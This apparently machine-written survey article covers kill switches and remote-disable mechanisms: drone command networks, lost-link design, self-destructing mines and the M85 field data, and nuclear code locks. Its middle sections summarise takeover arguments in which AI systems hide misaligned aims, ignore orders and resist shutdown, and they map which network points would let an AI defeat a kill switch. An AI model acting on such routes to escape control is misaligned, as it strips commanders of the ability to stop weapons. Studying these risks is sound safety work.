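# Kill switches and remote disable mechanisms in autonomous weapons

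## Kill switches, command networks and defection by AI systems

A kill switch in an autonomous weapon is any built-in means of making the weapon stop working. Some are simple, such as a timer that detonates a landmine after a fixed number of days, or a battery that runs out and disables the fuze. Others depend on a message, such as an order to shut down or a code the weapon needs before it will arm. Engineers designed most of them to guard against accidents, theft and enemy capture. A newer concern is that AI systems that help run an armed force might turn against the people they serve from inside the network that carries the orders.

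Armed forces are investing heavily in autonomy. On 30 September 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). Two months later, the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for firming up the command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Pentagon's existing group for autonomous warfare started in late 2025 with $225 million, and its fiscal year 2027 budget request was roughly $54 billion.

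### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most American writers start from the definition in the Pentagon's current directive, which says an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, 2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon with a stop button can still be autonomous. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the drafters dropped the word "human" before "operator" but still defined an operator as a person. On that reading, an AI program is not an operator, so a weapon that takes its targets from one is acting without operator intervention.

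Such weapons are older than the current debate. The Israeli Harpy arguably met the definition in the early 1990s. It is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that waits over an area for a target, in this case an enemy radar, and destroys itself in hitting it. Sources disagree about whether anyone has fielded the modern, AI-driven kind. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets with no operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that the V2U comes closest. A few pages later, they write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The V2U's makers have probably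 built the capacity, but outsiders do not seem to know how often it works.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it is allowed to do as well as what it can do. The American firm Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack. Just Security concludes that a potentially autonomous weapon is reportedly being run as a semi-autonomous one, which attacks only targets an operator has chosen. Anyone who can rewrite the software and procedures that restrict a weapon in this way can change whether it operates autonomously.

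### Five mechanisms for stopping a weapon

In the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Pentagon commits itself to keeping "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Designers have five broad ways of doing that:

- A self-destruct mechanism destroys the weapon after a set time, on a particular event or on command.
- Remote deactivation stops the weapon by a message from elsewhere.
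- A geofence is a boundary in the weapon's memory that the weapon's software prevents it from crossing, or outside which the weapon will not fire.
- Limited endurance stops the weapon when its fuel, charge or ammunition runs out; in mines the same idea goes by the name of self-deactivation, because the weapon becomes harmless once a part it needs, usually the battery, is spent.
- A code lock keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the correct code, and on American nuclear weapons it bears the name permissive action link.

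### One order, from commander to drone

A commander who wanted to call off a drone already over its target area would enter the order in command software, which shows where every friendly drone is and what it is doing. Ukraine's version, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now coordinates a fleet of around 400 drone types.

The order goes to a ground station, the computers and antennas from which operators fly the drone. The station turns the order into a short digital message, encrypts it so that outsiders cannot read it, and attaches a digital signature. A radio sends the message directly if the drone is near enough, and a satellite or relay aircraft passes it on if the drone is beyond the horizon. A computer on the drone checks the signature and discards the message if the check fails. Otherwise, the order reaches the software that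 steers the drone and controls its warhead, and the drone breaks off and flies home. Details vary by weapon, and cheap drones omit some of these steps, but a remote stop order works only if every stage between the commander and the drone works. The command network consists of all these links, computers and keys, and the staff who run them.

A single strike by one small first-person-view drone still involves three to six people, according to Bondar and Mande, who regard software as the only way to reduce that number. They also argue that software which assigns targets to drones should count as an autonomous weapon once it can do so without a person. Their concern is accountability and military advantage, but replacing people with software also removes those who might have noticed that an order looked wrong.

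Command networks rely heavily on digital signatures to authenticate orders. The authority that issues orders holds a signing key, which is a very long secret number. Each weapon holds a matching number that can check signatures but cannot make them, so an enemy who captures a drone cannot use its number to sign orders. To sign an order, a computer combines the signing key with the full text of the order, producing a signature that is valid only for that text. If anyone alters a single character, the check fails. Designers usually add a serial number or a time so that an enemy cannot record a genuine order and reuse it later. A successful check shows only that someone with the signing key signed that exact message, not who signed it or whether a lawful commander approved it. Signatures also cannot ensure that the message arrives.

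New software reaches the drone by a separate route, the update channel. A contractor or a military team writes the new version, an official approves it, and it is signed with a key to show that it is genuine. Then a technician loads it from a maintenance computer, or the network sends it by radio. The drone also checks this signature before replacing its old software. Unlike an order, which changes what the drone does on one flight, an update can change how the drone treats every later order, including orders to stop.

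The Pentagon already expects AI systems to write some of this software. *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* (MeriTalk, 2026) describes an instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, that requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified. A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. The reviewer is then the main safeguard, because a signature is valid even if the signed code is bad.

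### What the weapon does when no message arrives

Drones routinely lose contact with their operators when jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth cuts the connection. This is called lost link. Designers have to decide in advance what the weapon will do when it happens, and they have two basic options.

In a stop-on-command design, the weapon works until it receives a valid order to stop, so it keeps operating if it loses contact. A permission-based design requires the weapon to hold a valid permission with an expiry time, so a weapon that loses contact stops when its permission expires. For example, a drone whose permission lasts thirty minutes and is renewed every ten by its ground station can miss two renewals in a row without interrupting its mission. If the commander sends the last renewal at noon, the drone stops working by half past twelve, even if no later message reaches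 it.

An opponent can keep a stop-on-command weapon running just by blocking the stop order. Keeping a permission-based weapon running is much harder, because the opponent needs a supply of fresh, valid permissions, and therefore a signing key or control of the weapon itself.

Jamming is the reason to build weapons that keep operating until they are told to stop. An enemy who jams the radio can disarm every permission-based weapon in range once the permissions lapse. Bondar and Mande call dependence on the operator's link the one critical weakness of today's drones, most of which crash or drift off course without it. Russia values the V2U because it can keep working where radio control fails. The ability to operate without a radio link makes autonomous weapons attractive on a jammed battlefield, but it also makes them hard to call back.

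One compromise appeared in the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, since superseded. It required a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, it would not select and attack targets that an authorized person had not already selected. Losing communications therefore ended the authority to choose new targets, but it did not end the flight or rule out an attack on a target already chosen. Another compromise is to make each permission last longer, which lets the weapon operate through more jamming but also lengthens the wait before it stops. Timers and batteries avoid the problem because they run down whether or not a message arrives.

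### The defection scenario

Jamming and capture are the ordinary threats to a kill switch. A more unusual threat is defection, in which AI systems, possibly many at once, go from doing their assigned work to acting against the people they serve.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how AI systems might defect without anyone building a malicious machine. Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what their makers intend), begins with training, in which developers search through enormous numbers of possible programs and keep those that perform well. A program that seeks influence would also perform well, because people trust programs with more when they perform well. Training therefore may not weed out such programs, and more testing may only train them to look harmless. They do useful work for a long time. Eventually society depends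 so heavily on automation that it could not recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail together. At that point the programs no longer have an incentive to behave. He expects such a failure to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few systems fail, their failure adds to the disturbance, and others follow.

He also describes a quieter version, which bears most directly on kill switches. As armies automate, leaders' control comes to depend on a complicated system. One day "military leaders might issue an order and find it is ignored". They become alarmed and issue further orders, which run into the same problem, as would a shutdown command sent through the same system.

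In the comments under the essay, Carl Shulman objected that its phrasing led people to imagine a takeover without robot armies, when every serious army would be robotic by that stage. Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of the influence he meant, but he thought failure would come well before machines could beat a united humanity in open war, since there are easier ways to fail. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he said that once people have delegated enough work to a collective of AI systems more powerful than themselves, the collective could stop them from undoing the change.

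In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets motive aside and asks whether AI systems with roughly human abilities could overthrow humanity if they were already coordinating to do so. He argues mainly from the number of copies that could run at once. He assumes that training such a system takes about 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. The computers that trained it could then supply 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years, enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is over a hundred times the number of personnel in the US armed forces, including reserves.

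In the version where AI is widely used, those copies help run companies and perhaps fly military drones and aircraft. They mostly behave well while they wait for an opening, as a discontented population does before a revolution. Karnofsky argues that even if people tried to switch off the servers, a population this large would probably find some computers beyond their reach, through human allies or by faking normal work. He adds that defending a piece of territory might be fairly straightforward if the AI systems already operated enough weapons.

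The scenarios in both essays require four conditions. AI systems must hold real positions in the armed forces and the economy. Their aims must differ from their operators' aims, and the difference must survive training and testing. Enough of them must defect at about the same time, either by agreement or because a single shock triggers them all. People must fail to notice until it is too late. Neither essay offers evidence that AI systems could break into a military network; Karnofsky relies on a general impression that security holes are widespread.

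### Who doubts it

The assumption that AI systems would defect together has drawn the sharpest criticism. Richard Ngo, also replying to Christiano, pointed out that the AI systems with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have reason to police one another. Every world leader could launch a coup tomorrow, and the world might not recover, but he said that this does not make it likely. Wei Dai answered with China's warlord era, when many military commanders broke away without strong coordination. Ngo came to think that the answer depends on scale, and that coordination against opposition looks difficult for systems with the power of companies but fairly easy for systems with the power of countries. The warlords seem the better comparison for armed forces, because a commander with his own weapons needs no common plan once the central authority has lost control.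 Karnofsky says only that the systems would have many ways to communicate, such as email.

In the same discussion, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid the catastrophe.

Dubber and Lazar (2025) raise a more practical objection in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They find most accounts of lost control vague about how a misaligned system would do large-scale damage. They argue that physical weapons need fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so one rogue platform is closer to an industrial accident than to a catastrophe. They worry far more about AI agents in cyberspace, which need none of these. Their argument seems right for a single drone, but it holds for a fleet only as long as people control the fuel and the workshops. Dubber and Lazar also count on physical controls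 and human overrides to limit the harm, but whether those would work is itself in question.

A smaller problem, the "stop button problem", can look like defection. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of a unit instructed to "defend at all costs". When tension eases and its commanders recall it, the unit treats the recall as contrary to its objective and keeps fighting. This can happen with a single weapon that has a badly chosen goal, without any conspiracy or control of the network. The example is hypothetical, and no test supports it.

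### Five points of compromise

How much of the command network the AI systems controlled would decide which kill switches still worked. There are five places to consider.

An AI that controlled the radio, satellite and cable links could delay or drop messages but could not forge a signed one. The weapon uses signatures to verify orders, permissions and updates, so an AI that could use the signing keys could issue all three. An AI that controlled the update channel could replace the weapon's software, including the part that carries out stop orders, if it also had a signature or could get a person to approve the change. The onboard computer is the last stage before the motor and the warhead. An AI that controlled it could ignore any stop mechanism that runs through that computer, though not necessarily one on a separate circuit. Supply and maintenance cover fuel, batteries, ammunition, spare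 parts and the people or machines that deliver them. An AI that controlled these could return a weapon to service after it had run down.

Military planners already know about most of these problems. The 2012 directive lists degraded communications, coding errors, enemy cyberattacks and infiltration of industry among the causes of weapon failure (reproduced in Federation of American Scientists, 2012). It was written with human enemies and ordinary faults in mind, which tend to affect one place at a time.

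Dung and Mai (2025) argue that layering safeguards on AI systems helps only to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons. The same applies to weapons. If two mechanisms each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, both fail together one time in a hundred. If both accept orders signed with the same key, losing that key defeats both.

An AI could gain control of the five points in any order, and it need not control them all. A model that the manufacturer installed to steer a drone has access to the onboard computer from the start but may never have access to a signing key. A model that runs command software for a headquarters might be authorized to sign routine orders but have no way to refuel aircraft.

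## Self-destructing mines and submunitions

Mines and the bomblets inside cluster shells have a longer record of self-destruction than any other weapon. They are much simpler than AI-guided drones, but like them, a mine can attack without an operator. It attacks whatever sets it off, and its owner usually cannot call it off. States have therefore written rules about when mines must stop working, and deminers have counted how many failed to do so.

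### The one-hour rule of 1907

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 regulates automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Article 1 forbids laying unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed their target.

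A drifting mine may stay armed for at most an hour after its owner's control ends, which makes this an early rule similar to the permission-based design. The rules for anchored mines and torpedoes set the limit by an event rather than by time. None of these rules depends on a message reaching the weapon.

The convention is better evidence of what states thought possible in 1907 than of how well the devices worked. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study of the treaty and its history, finds that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war, although it influenced customary law on sea mines. The convention also covers only contact mines, not modern mines that react to a ship's magnetic field or noise.

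### Thirty days and 120 days

The United Nations' *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* governs land mines. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The amended protocol has been in force since December 1998, and the United Nations lists 106 parties to it.

The strictest rules apply to anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance by artillery, rockets or aircraft, which must have a self-destruct mechanism and, as a backup, self-deactivation. An army may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without either feature if it marks, fences and watches the area and clears the mines before leaving. It is excused from these duties if an enemy attack forces it out. Scattered anti-vehicle mines must have a self-destruct or similar mechanism and a backup, but both are required only "to the extent feasible".

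The reliability standard in the protocol's Technical Annex, as usually quoted, allows no more than 10 percent of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 to work as a mine after 120 days, once the backup has had time to act. An army that scatters 10,000 mines may have up to 1,000 left after 30 days and at most 10 working after 120. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its limit, the backup has to disable at least 990 of the remaining 1,000, or 99 percent. The drafters accepted a fairly unreliable self-destruct mechanism because they expected the backup to be much better.

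### Why a flat battery makes a good backup

A second fuze needs a working igniter and detonator, and often a main fuze that has armed properly. If any of these is faulty, the explosive stays in place and may still go off. A battery backup disables the mine when the battery runs out. In a mine with an electronic fuze, the battery supplies the current that fires the detonator, so the mine cannot explode under someone's foot once the battery is flat. Most battery faults, such as a leak or a corroded contact, also cut off the current, so they shorten the mine's life. Sharing a part with the main fuze usually weakens a backup, but here it helps because the mine cannot fire without the battery.

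Self-deactivation by battery exhaustion only works if the fuze needs electricity. An old pressure mine with a spring-driven striker has no battery and can stay dangerous for decades. The exhaustion must also be irreversible, as the protocol's definition of self-deactivation requires, because a recharged battery could make the mine work again. Even after the battery dies, the explosive remains in the ground, and a deminer who finds the mine cannot assume that the battery is dead. The protocol also forbids giving a self-deactivating mine an anti-handling device, a booby trap against removal, that can still work after the mine has stopped working.

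### The M85 in Lebanon

The most careful field measurement of a self-destruct mechanism is of the M85 bomblet, which Israel Military Industries developed to fix the high failure rates of older American bomblets. The M85 weighs 292 grams, and the 155 mm artillery shells that Israel fired into southern Lebanon in 2006 each held 49 of them. As the bomblet arms in flight, it lights a slow-burning fuse. If the bomblet does not explode on landing, the fuse should set it off 15 seconds after lighting, normally five to seven seconds after impact.

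The maker of the M85 bomblet claimed a failure rate below 1 percent, and British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed 0.74 percent. In 2006, Norway tested its own stock by firing 9,408 bomblets onto a gravel range, and 104 of them (1.11 percent) failed to explode.

King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, compared these claims with the duds on the ground. King is a bomb disposal specialist, Dullum worked for Norway's state defense research institute, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a mine clearance charity that campaigns against cluster munitions. Israel had not released its firing data, so they worked out from the debris how many bomblets had fallen. Each shell leaves an empty casing, a base section and sometimes a crater, so they counted the shells and multiplied by 49, the number of bomblets in each. A trained team then searched the surface and the top 20 centimeters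 of soil, photographing each dud and recording its position. They added duds that the Lebanese army had already removed, if they could establish where those had lain. They left out shells that had crashed unopened or opened too low, because the bomblets had not caused those failures.

Three sites gave firm figures:

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
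| CBU 804 | at most 4 | 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together that is 42 duds from 392 bomblets, where a 1 percent failure rate would have left about four.

King and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is biased, because they chose from sites where someone had already reported unexploded bomblets, which excluded any strike that left none. The highest figure comes from a single shell, and a clearance group at another site estimated only 1.5 to 3 percent, although it expected to find more in a full search. Ten percent may therefore be too high as an average for the whole war. But if the true rate were 1 percent, three shells would usually leave one or two duds, and 17 would be very unlikely. Conditions also favored the M85, since the ground was mostly hard, the ammunition was well kept, and the crews were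 professionals under little return fire.

Part of the gap between failure rates in tests and in combat comes from the guns. In Norway, the failure rate rose from 0.92 to 1.47 percent with a stronger propellant charge, which makes the shell spin faster and puts more strain on the fuzes. Israel's guns have longer barrels and can fire with an even stronger charge, but nobody outside its army knows which charges it used.

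The self-destruct mechanism also helped less than its name suggests. It can work only if the bomblet has fully armed, and at least 20 different faults can interrupt arming. It also fires the same detonator as the impact fuze, so a bad detonator makes both fail. In Lebanon, about half the duds from shells that had opened normally were fully armed, which means that both mechanisms had failed. The Norwegian tests could not have shown much of this, because almost every bomblet exploded on impact with the hard gravel. The self-destruct mechanism was tested only 35 times and worked 26 times. It cut the failure rate from 1.38 percent to 1.11 percent, preventing about a fifth of the duds.

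The maker also quoted a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 percent, which counts only duds that have fully armed. By that measure, the rate in Lebanon was about 5 percent. The unarmed duds were also dangerous. When Norwegian researchers tumbled 93 of them in cement mixers to imitate rough handling, 18 exploded, although the institute that designed the trial had expected no explosions.

To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.06 percent, a tester needs 4,992 bomblets to work without a failure. If one fails, the total number of tests needed rises to 7,905. The mine protocol's limit of one in 1,000 requires 2,995 tests without a failure. The figures for tests without failures come from (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance that *n* devices all work if each fails with probability *p*. The tester needs enough devices to bring that chance below 5 percent.

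### How the maker and the users responded

In Ynetnews' *IDF to halt use of US cluster bombs*, Israeli defense officials objected to United Nations findings about Israel's cluster munitions as a whole, not to the M85 counts in particular. The UN's clearance center in Lebanon estimated that 25 percent of the munitions had failed. The officials put the rate at under 15 percent and blamed American ammunition that was badly designed or too old. Israel had since begun switching to the M85, whose maker still claimed a failure rate of less than 1 percent. By 2018 the company's website no longer listed the M85, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*.

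Other countries that owned the bomblet responded differently. Switzerland said it had modified its version, but King and colleagues replied that small design changes would not address most causes of failure. Britain proposed a treaty text that would ban only bomblets without a fail-safe mechanism. Norway extended a moratorium on its stock.

### What the 2008 treaty requires

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, negotiated in 2008, does not exempt bomblets solely because they have self-destruct mechanisms. Østern (2025) recalls in *M85 study revisited* that many governments had wanted this exemption, and some had wanted a maximum failure rate of 1 percent. The negotiators had the M85 findings available when they rejected the exemption.

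The treaty exempts weapons with submunitions only if they meet five conditions. As usually summarized, the weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each must weigh more than four kilograms, detect and attack a single target, and have both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivation feature. The M85 meets none of these conditions. One shell holds forty-nine of them, each weighs under a third of a kilogram and has no sensor to find a target, and the backup is a burning fuse with no battery.

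The limit on numbers matters because even a low failure rate leaves many duds when an army fires millions of bomblets. Israel fired an estimated four million bomblets of all types into southern Lebanon, and a 1 percent failure rate would have left 40,000 duds.

Lithuania reopened the argument in September 2024, when it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty and cited modern munitions with "enhanced safety mechanisms and self-destruct features". Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), which accompanied a reissue of the M85 study, denies that anyone can build a submunition with a 1 percent failure rate in combat. The charity presents no field counts newer than those from Lebanon, and the passage that Østern quotes from Lithuania's notice gives no failure rate. Until someone measures a newer design in combat, the Lebanese figures seem the better guide.

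### American landmine policy

US administrations have disagreed about whether reliable self-destruction makes landmines acceptable. In 2014 the Obama administration stopped producing and acquiring anti-personnel mines and barred their use outside the Korean Peninsula. The first Trump administration allowed what it called non-persistent mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, as the Stimson Center recounts. In June 2022 the Biden administration again barred the use of anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy*. Even so, it announced in late 2024 that it would supply them to Ukraine under a "limited exception" to its transfer policy, as Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports.

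The current rules are an interim policy that the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon is now called, issued on 2 December 2025. Every activated mine, however troops lay it, must self-destruct within 30 days and have a backup self-deactivation feature. This is stricter than the protocol, which lets an army omit both features from hand-laid mines in fenced areas. The policy sets no geographic limits and lets regional commanders decide when to use the mines. The secretary ordered a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, by early March 2026. The interim rules remain in force until he signs a permanent policy, and it is unclear whether he has.

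The policy depends on mines deactivating on time. In 2020 Pentagon officials put the chance that an anti-personnel mine would stay active past its set time at 6 in 1 million, according to The Washington Times (2020). Demonstrating that rate directly would take about half a million tests without a failure. The officials more likely multiplied the failure rate of the self-destruct mechanism by that of the battery, which is valid only if the two fail independently. Independence is more plausible for a timer and a battery than for the M85's two fuzes, though damage on landing could still affect both the timer and the battery.

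The wartime reliability of American self-destructing mines is disputed. US forces used about 118,000 of them in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. At the reported dud rate of 0.01 percent, about 12 should have been left, but a clearance contractor found 1,977 in just one of Kuwait's seven battlefield sectors, according to *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO. That is 1.7 percent of all the mines used, without counting the other six sectors. The Pentagon did not support these figures but gave the auditors no others, and it complained of factual inaccuracies and speculation in their draft.

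The contractor's count suggests that the self-destruct mechanism failed far more often than the Pentagon expected, so more mines had to be disabled by their batteries running down. It does not disprove the officials' figure of 6 in 1 million, because a mine that fails to self-destruct may still have a dead battery.

### A timer without a receiver

The interim policy also lets the services buy area-denial systems that commanders can switch on remotely when a threat appears and off when it passes. The clause begins "notwithstanding the policy set forth above", which seems to exempt these systems from the 30-day rule. A receiver in the system lets a commander end the danger early, but an enemy can jam the off command, and anyone who obtains the signing key can switch the minefield back on.

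A mine with only a timer and a battery has no receiver, so nobody can remotely extend its life or stop it early, even with control of the command network and a genuine signing key. Where crews can choose how long a mine will last, they have to do so before laying it. If a ceasefire takes effect on the third day of a 30-day timer, the mines can keep killing for another 27 days, and the army that laid them has to keep its own troops out of the minefield.

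## Code locks on nuclear weapons

The most developed code lock is the permissive action link, or PAL, which the United States has fitted to nuclear weapons since the early 1960s. Most technical details are secret, so the public account comes from congressional testimony, a few declassified papers and a small number of books, notably Peter Stein and Peter Feaver's *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987).

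### Why the United States locked its bombs

Before the locks were introduced, an American inspection team visited allied airfields in West Germany and Turkey. It found aircraft ready for takeoff with working nuclear bombs aboard and a German or Turkish pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the team asked what he would do if the pilot started to leave without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

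The computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that the locks had two purposes. They were meant to keep American control of weapons that were physically in allied hands, and to let the army place small nuclear weapons near the West German border, where invading forces might overrun them in the first days of a war. A locked weapon was useless to the invaders and to a desperate junior officer who wanted to fire it without orders.

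Rogue American commanders were a lesser concern. Some officers worried about General Thomas Power, who ran Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and long-range missiles. One of them later said Power could have launched the force under certain conditions, and knew it. But Bellovin argues that President Kennedy could never have won over Congress by saying the locks were meant to restrain his own generals.

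In June 1962 Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160* reproduces a censored copy of the order. The armed forces had resisted the locks but came to accept them because locked weapons could be spread over more sites, making them harder for an enemy to destroy or seize.

Installation took much longer than the order implied. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no PALs during the Cuban missile crisis that October, so Kennedy sent orders for the American commander there to destroy them rather than let anyone fire them without presidential permission. In 1974, when two NATO members, apparently Greece and Turkey, fought each other, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many short-range nuclear weapons still lacked the locks and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted those weapons. The armed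 forces took two more years to finish installing the locks.

### From combination locks to coded electronics

The first locks were mechanical combination locks. Some blocked the space where a firing component had to go, and others broke an electrical circuit or covered the arming controls. Later types were electrical and did more:

| Type | Code length | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lock | 3 digits, later 4 | The longer code let two people hold half each |
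| Category A | 4 digits | An electromechanical switch for missile warheads, worked by a portable device |
| Category B | 4 digits | Control from an aircraft cockpit; later models limited wrong tries |
| Category C | 6 digits | A longer code, with a limit on wrong tries |
| Category D | 6 digits | Several codes per weapon, including ones for training and for disabling it |
| Category F | 12 digits | Microelectronics and a much longer code |

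Public sources differ on some of these details, including the length of the Category A code. According to Stein and Feaver, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had the older mechanical locks in 1981.

A short code is weak if an intruder can keep guessing. Four digits allow 10,000 codes, and someone who entered one every ten seconds could try them all in about 28 hours. If the lock shuts down after five wrong tries, an intruder has one chance in 200,000 of guessing a six-digit code and one in 200 billion of guessing a twelve-digit code. But this limit also lets anyone who can reach the keypad disable the weapon by entering five wrong codes.

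An intruder might also try to bypass the lock, which designers recognized as the harder problem. In 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory gave up on an indestructible lock and worked instead on a weapon that would ruin itself if anyone tampered with it. By 1964 they had shown that this approach worked. In Category D and F weapons, the lock is deep inside the weapon, behind a protective barrier. Tampering or entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon until the factory rebuilds it.

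Stein and Feaver reported the prevailing belief that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off a code-locked weapon without the code. Outsiders cannot check this because the designs and any test results are secret, and there is no public record of an enemy capturing an American nuclear weapon and trying to set it off.

The nearest real case is Ukraine, which was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up. Russia controlled the electronic locks and the command system, and in 1994 Ukraine agreed to have the weapons destroyed. Lacking the codes probably made the arsenal less valuable to Ukraine. But nobody is known to have tried to break the Soviet locks, and sources disagree about how closely they resembled American ones.

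Kennedy's order may also have contributed to the digital signatures that command networks now use. These signatures rely on public-key cryptography, which academics first published in 1976. Bellovin (2004) recounts in slides for a talk that a retired chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency (NSA) called the order the basis for the agency's invention of public-key cryptography in the 1960s. Gus Simmons of Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, agreed. The claim rests on their recollections. The PALs in service probably do not use the method directly, because their codes are too short. Sandia's teaching material mentions a public-key prototype that never entered service.

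### Strong links and weak links

Code locks guard against unauthorized use, but nuclear weapons also need protection against fire, lightning and crashes, any of which could send stray current to the detonators. When a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, the accident triggered all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of its bombs.

Designers enclosed the firing parts in a barrier that keeps out electricity. Current can enter only through strong links, which are rugged motor-driven switches that normally hold the circuit open. A weapon usually has two. One closes when it receives a signal showing that an operator intends the weapon to explode, and the other when sensors detect the right kind of flight, which for a missile means hard acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration.

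A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to fire and that fails early in an accident. A common example is the capacitor that stores the firing charge, which is made of materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. Designers place it close to the strong links so that a fire reaches both. The capacitor fails first, and the weapon can no longer fire even if the heat later welds a strong link shut. The most likely faults in the battery of a self-deactivating mine also leave the weapon harmless.

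Each strong link must block stray current with a failure rate below one in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both fail less than once in a million accidents, which is the American requirement. Designers give the two links different opening signals so that one stray pattern cannot open both.

The operator's signal is a fixed sequence, 24 steps long in some designs, with two possible values at each step. A random sequence of that length would match it about once in 17 million tries. The sequence is usually not secret, because it only guards against accidents. The weapon also needs a secret code to guard against saboteurs, who could look up the sequence.

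Designers also forbid the components between the operator's signal generator and the strong link from storing the sequence, so a faulty component cannot send it by mistake. The same principle would be valuable in an autonomous weapon. If the onboard computer does not hold the arming code, and the lock sits on a separate circuit, no change to the computer's software can arm the warhead. Each flight would need a new code, though, because the computer could copy a code that passed through it and reuse it later.

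### Always and never

Commanders want a nuclear weapon that always works when the president orders it and never works otherwise. A lock helps prevent use without that order, but it also makes the weapon somewhat less reliable when the order comes, because a crew must receive the code and enter it correctly, and the lock must then open.

For decades, US Navy submarines carried missiles without PALs because messages to a submarine are slow and uncertain, and there was little danger of anyone capturing one at sea. The Navy relied instead on procedures that needed several keys and the participation of most of the crew, and it added a coded control to its submarines only in the 1990s. A drone under jamming also has trouble receiving messages, but an enemy could capture it more easily.

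The armed forces put a lot of effort into checking whether nuclear weapons would always work when ordered. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes how US Strategic Command, the successor to Strategic Air Command, estimates the chance that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step needed to commit a weapon. The command's tests include simulated Minuteman launches twice a year. It does not combine this estimate with its reliability figures for the weapons themselves, so the overall chance that an ordered weapon would work is unknown.

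War plans can also pressure the people who give launch orders. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, said that planners had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first enemy warhead arrived (quoted in Blair, 2014). Code locks don't protect against a hasty order, because it would come with a valid code.

The locks also provide protection mainly before a strike is ordered. According to War on the Rocks, American nuclear controls focus on preventing unauthorized use until the president authorizes a strike, and the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike. Once a PAL is unlocked, it no longer prevents the weapon's use, and only a separate destruct command could stop a missile that has left its silo.

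### The eight zeros

The best-known story about nuclear code locks is that Strategic Air Command made them pointless on the Minuteman, a land-based missile that entered service during the Cuban missile crisis and grew to a force of 1,000. Bruce Blair described this in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), drawing on his time as a Minuteman launch officer. He wrote that the command feared crews would not have the codes when they needed them, so it set the code to 00000000 in every launch center. Until 1977, he said, the launch checklist had crews confirm that the switches read zero. As the column's title suggests, Blair thought civilian leaders did not know. He had recently asked Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, what he had believed about the locks at the time.

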